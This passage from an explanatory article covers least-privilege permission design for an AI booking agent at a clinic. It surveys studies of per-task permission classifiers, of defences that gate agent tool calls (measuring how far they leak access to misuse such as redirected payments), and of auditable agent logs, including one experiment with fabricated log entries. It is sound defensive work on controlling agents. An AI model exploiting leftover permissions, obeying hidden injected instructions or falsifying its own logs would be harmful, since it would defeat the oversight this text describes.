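The clinic therefore removes 33 units and keeps 15. It requires approval for the other two, merging records and transferring a day's appointments. The 33 units are 66% of the original total, or 82% when weighted by sensitivity and number of records.

### A standing role, access per task, or approval

An organisation can grant the remaining permissions in three ways, and it can combine them.

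| Arrangement | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower standing role | The account always holds one reduced set of permissions | Easy to set up and check | Every task can use permissions that only some tasks need |
| Access per task | A program issues a short-lived credential for each task | A hijacked task can use only that task's permissions | Someone has to work out what each task needs |
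| Approval on request | A person approves each use | Suits rare or drastic actions | Causes delays, and people may stop reading the requests |

AWS recommends issuing credentials for each task that carry only the permissions the task requires and expire after 15 to 60 minutes. Silverlock proposes writing a template for each kind of task. When a task starts, software grants only those permissions in the template that both the agent and the person behind the request are entitled to use. The organisation then needs one policy per kind of task, however many tasks the agent handles.

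To move an appointment at the clinic, the agent needs four units to read the patient's appointments and phone number, see when the doctor is free, and change the booking. If a hidden instruction redirected the agent during that task, the agent could use only those four units instead of 15. But a task arrives every two minutes on average, so if each task's credential lasted 15 minutes, seven or eight would be valid at any moment unless the software revoked each one when its task ended.

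Approval works only if people rarely have to give it. Silverlock compares constant approvals to Windows User Account Control, which asked for confirmation so often that people clicked through without reading. The clinic's agent makes about 1,500 tool calls a day, too many for a receptionist to consider individually, but two or three approvals a month are manageable. Each approval should cover one exact action, such as merging two named records, and then expire.

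### How well software can set permissions by task

If software could predict each task's permissions from the request, nobody would have to sort tasks by hand. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, which Halil Burak Noyan published in September 2026, tested this idea on 600 synthetic requests at a fictional company with six departments and 15 possible permissions. Each request had a label listing the permissions it needed.

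Noyan combined three controls. A fixed list limited which permissions each department's agents could ever hold. A classifier, a small language model trained on 500 of the requests, predicted the permissions each task needed. A set of rules then banned risky combinations, such as reading a database and sending data to outside websites. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk and measured how much weight each arrangement removed, compared with granting all 15 permissions every time.

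| Arrangement | Weighted access removed |
|---|---|
| Department limits alone | 27.9% |
| Classifier alone | 84.2% |
| Department limits and classifier | 84.4% |
| All three controls | 84.4% |

Across the 100 test requests, the full system withheld at least one needed permission from 23% of tasks. These errors increase the measure of access removed. Adding department limits to the classifier raised that measure by another 0.2 points, but only because two tasks lost a permission they needed.

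Noyan decided beforehand that a usable system must withhold a needed permission from fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90, where precision is the share of granted permissions that tasks needed, averaged over the types of permission. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model that Noyan tried as the classifier, withheld a needed permission from only 11% of tasks but granted an unneeded one in 42%. The trained classifier withheld a needed permission from 21% of tasks and granted an unneeded one in 23%.

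Better classifiers may not solve this, because some permissions were too broad. "Read the database" alone accounted for 34% of the remaining weighted excess, and Noyan suggests splitting it by the sensitivity of the data. The clinic already does something similar, with separate units for insurance details and laboratory results.

All the test requests were legitimate, so the evaluation doesn't show how the classifier would respond to a request written to deceive it. This gap is serious for the clinic, because any patient can write text that a classifier would read. A 23% error rate would also leave 69 of the clinic's 300 daily tasks without something they needed. Fixed templates wouldn't entirely avoid these problems, since software would still have to identify the kind of task each message describes.

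For now, the clinic keeps a standing role with 15 units and adds approval for the two rare ones. Insurance details would be a good first candidate for per-task access, because the agent needs them only to register new patients.

### Enforcing the policy and testing again

The clinic enforces the policy in three stages, a week apart:

1. It removes the ten unused units that cover all patients at once. They account for 57% of the agent's original weighted access.
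2. It removes the other 20 unused units.
3. It takes the account out of the reception group, which ends its access to laboratory results, and removes the other two unneeded units.

Before each stage, the clinic writes down who may reverse it and on what grounds. In AgentCore, an administrator can return a policy to LOG_ONLY mode without deleting it, and the change takes effect within seconds. The clinic's own rollback restores a single unit for one week. If staff restored the whole old role whenever a booking failed, the emergency fix could easily become permanent.

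To check that the access is gone, an investigator uses the agent's credential to attempt each of the 33 removed operations on an invented patient, running destructive ones only on a test copy. All 33 should fail. The investigator also has to repeat the inventory's search for other identities the agent could use, and revoke any old credentials that still have the earlier permissions.

The clinic then reruns the simulated workload, including the 100 requests with misspelled names. While the agent had "find patient", it completed 95 of these. Without the tool, it completes 93. The difference might suggest that the removal did some harm, but 100 runs can't distinguish it from no change:

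difference = 0.93 − 0.95 = −0.02

standard error = √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100 + 0.93 × 0.07 / 100) ≈ 0.034

95% interval ≈ −0.02 ± 1.96 × 0.034, or −0.09 to +0.05

The true effect could therefore be anything from a fall of nine percentage points to a rise of five. Comparing the same 100 requests one by one doesn't show whether the effect is real either. In the clearest possible case, only two requests changed, both from success to failure. Even then, if each change were equally likely to go in either direction, both would go the same way half the time.

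The clinic would need about 2,200 runs with the tool and 2,200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of two percentage points. At three cents a run, that would cost about $132. The extra runs may not be worth doing. Each month the clinic receives about 450 requests with unrecognised names, so a two-point fall would mean nine more failed bookings, which a receptionist can complete. The clinic had decided beforehand to accept a fall of up to ten points to prevent the agent from accessing laboratory results, and 100 runs are enough to show that a larger fall is unlikely.

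### Access that the new policy leaves open

The agent can still misuse the 15 units it keeps. For example, "Read one named patient's appointments" lets it read the wrong patient's appointments, and an ordinary test may miss this because the agent doesn't happen to try it.

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, measured this kind of open access. They studied defences, meaning any software that decides whether an agent's tool call may run. Their program asks a defence about calls that the agent never made. It works with AgentDojo, an existing set of test tasks that come with model solutions. For each of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, the program:

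1. replays the model solution up to a certain point;
2. proposes a next call, which may be one the task needs or one it doesn't;
3. records whether the defence would allow the call;
4. repeats this with other calls and at other points.

In one task, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, which is rising from 1,100 to 1,200. A defence should let the agent make that change, but not set another amount or redirect a different payment to a stranger. All these calls use the same tool, so a defence that checks only the tool's name can't tell them apart.

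Sharma and colleagues weight each unneeded call by the harm it could do, from 1 for reading the user's own data to 27 for an irreversible transfer of money. They then calculate two scores:

leakage = weight of the unneeded calls allowed / weight of all unneeded calls proposed

sufficiency = needed calls allowed / all needed calls, averaged over tasks

The two scores are useful only together, because a defence that refuses everything has no leakage and one that allows everything has perfect sufficiency. The table shows each defence's scores on up to 3,551 distinct calls, with Claude Sonnet 5 making the defences' decisions. The last column comes from separate runs in which an agent attempted the tasks with and without each defence.

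| Defence | Leakage | Sufficiency | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | −11.3 points |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | −21.6 points |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 0.0 points |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | −35.1 points |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured | −3.4 points |
| Baseline that checks only tool names | 35.5% | 100% | Not measured |

Progent and AC4A have almost the same leakage, but an agent completed 87.6% of tasks with Progent and only 50.5% with AC4A. A company that compared only the access they left open would miss this difference. Progent also rewrites its policy during a task. When the researchers froze the original policy, leakage rose to 16.1% and sufficiency changed little. This is some evidence for narrowing permissions during a task as well as before it.

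The first four defences differ too little in leakage to rank them. Three identical runs of AC4A gave leakage of 11.1%, 13.6% and 9.6%. Auto mode's score is based on fewer calls, because its agent didn't always make the call the researchers requested. AgentDojo's checks confirmed only 27% of the labels that mark calls as needed or unneeded, and the rest depend on the researchers' rules.

Counting successful attacks would have been less informative, because AgentDojo's standard attack failed even against the researchers' undefended agent. A success rate of zero with a defence in place would therefore not have been evidence that the defence worked.

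The clinic can use the same method. While the agent is moving one patient's appointment, a test program can check whether the policy would let the agent read a second patient's records. Under the new standing role, it would. To close that gap, the clinic has to limit each task to the records of the patient it concerns, because removing units can't impose that limit.

### When the map expires

The clinic's results apply only to the agent it tested. Some changes call for repeating part of the work:

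| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model | The simulated workload |
| New instructions | The simulated workload, and the minimum scopes if the approved tasks have changed |
| New or altered tool | The inventory, the search for leftovers and the scenarios that might use the tool |
| New data source or group permission | The inventory and sensitivity labels, then the affected scenarios |

Model changes are the easiest to overlook, because a provider may update a model without telling its customers. Noyan warns that such an update could alter how a classifier grants permissions. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, switching Permission Assistant to a smaller model raised its leakage from 8.1% to 12.9% and lowered its sufficiency from 96.1% to 82.2%. Where a provider offers fixed model versions, the clinic should use one and rerun the workload before moving to the next. The workload's 1,160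 simulated runs cost about $35, at three cents each.

The clinic should also set an alert for any change to the account's permissions, including those inherited from groups, because a group change gave the agent access to laboratory results. The quarterly review that AWS recommends is a useful backstop, but on its own it could leave accidental access in place for up to three months.

### What an outside reviewer can check

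Suppose the clinic tells an insurer that its agent can reach only the data it needs. The insurer can't check that statement without knowing which permissions it covers or what evidence would count against it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that a claim must specify four things before anyone examines the evidence. The clinic might complete them like this:

| Element | The clinic's entry |
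|---|---|
| Policy and version | Booking-agent permissions, version 4: 15 standing units and two that require approval |
| Actions and period | Everything the agent's account did in the month after the last removal |
| Records and who writes them | The framework log, written by the clinic's software, and the database log, written by the company that hosts the database |
| Decision rule | One successful use of a removed unit contradicts the claim. A complete database log with no such use, and an approval for each use of the two rare units, supports it. Otherwise the result is undecidable |

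This claim concerns what the agent did. To check what it could do, the reviewer would examine the permission settings and repeat the 33 attempts that should fail.

The reviewer, in this case Zhao, should first check that the model, tool definitions and controls named in the records match those in service. A simulation of the clinic's agent when it still had "find patient" is evidence only about that earlier version.

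The records also need an independent source, because a log written only by the audited organisation can't be shown to be complete. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers made 28 omissions and fabrications in a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log detected none, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28. At the clinic, the hosting company's database log can serve as the second record, as long as every read of patient data goes through that database.

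A reviewer should also be able to repeat the analysis. Zhao published a script that fixes the version of every program it uses, and the script exactly reproduced the results of one benchmark, which applies fixed rules to saved configurations. An agent's behaviour varies, so the clinic should expect an exact match only when the reviewer rescores the agent's saved logs. New simulated runs should give similar rates, within the range that chance allows. For both checks, the reviewer needs the scenarios, the synthetic database, the scoring program and the exact software versions.

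The reviewer should then compare the result with a trivial baseline. In Zhao's example, a set of rules for spotting agent configurations with too many permissions scored 0.654 overall on a scale from 0 to 1, not much better than the 0.601 from flagging every configuration. On two of the six data sources, flagging everything did slightly better than the rules.

For the clinic, a natural baseline is to keep only what the original log shows the agent using.

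| Policy | Units removed | Needed units lost, including the two rare ones | Unneeded units kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original permissions | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Keep only what the log shows | 36 | 5 | 2 |
| The clinic's policy | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove everything | 50 | 17 | 0 |

The number of units removed is not enough to show which policy is better. The log-based policy removes more units than the clinic's, but it would block five operations that the agent needs and keep the agent's access to laboratory results and free-text notes.

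The clinic's own row looks perfect because the clinic wrote and scored the policy using the same judgements about what access was needed. The reviewer should ask someone independent to write minimum scopes for a sample of the tasks and check whether they match the clinic's. Zhao hasn't tested the method on real audits, and the main worked example uses constructed records, so the method is better treated as a sensible checklist than as a proven procedure.

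### Legal duties

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose. Article 25 applies the same principle to default settings, including how accessible the data is. Giving an appointment-booking agent access to laboratory results is hard to reconcile with either rule. The GDPR does not generally require organisations to log every read, but they must be able to demonstrate that they comply. Any personal data in the log must also be limited to what is necessary.

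The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically (Article 12) and to allow effective human oversight (Article 14). According to Zhao, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Guda and colleagues say that the people overseeing a high-risk agent must have the authority to stop it. An agent that only books appointments probably isn't high-risk, but one that decides which emergency patients to treat first could be. Zhao notes that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent, so a company could comply and still be unable to show which data its agent read.

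In the United States, most healthcare providers are subject to the privacy and security rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The privacy rule requires them to make reasonable efforts to limit their use of health information to the minimum necessary, with exceptions that include disclosures to other providers for treatment. The security rule requires them to record and examine activity in systems containing electronic health information. A clinic covered by HIPAA would therefore need to justify its agent's access to laboratory results and keep records of when the agent used that access.
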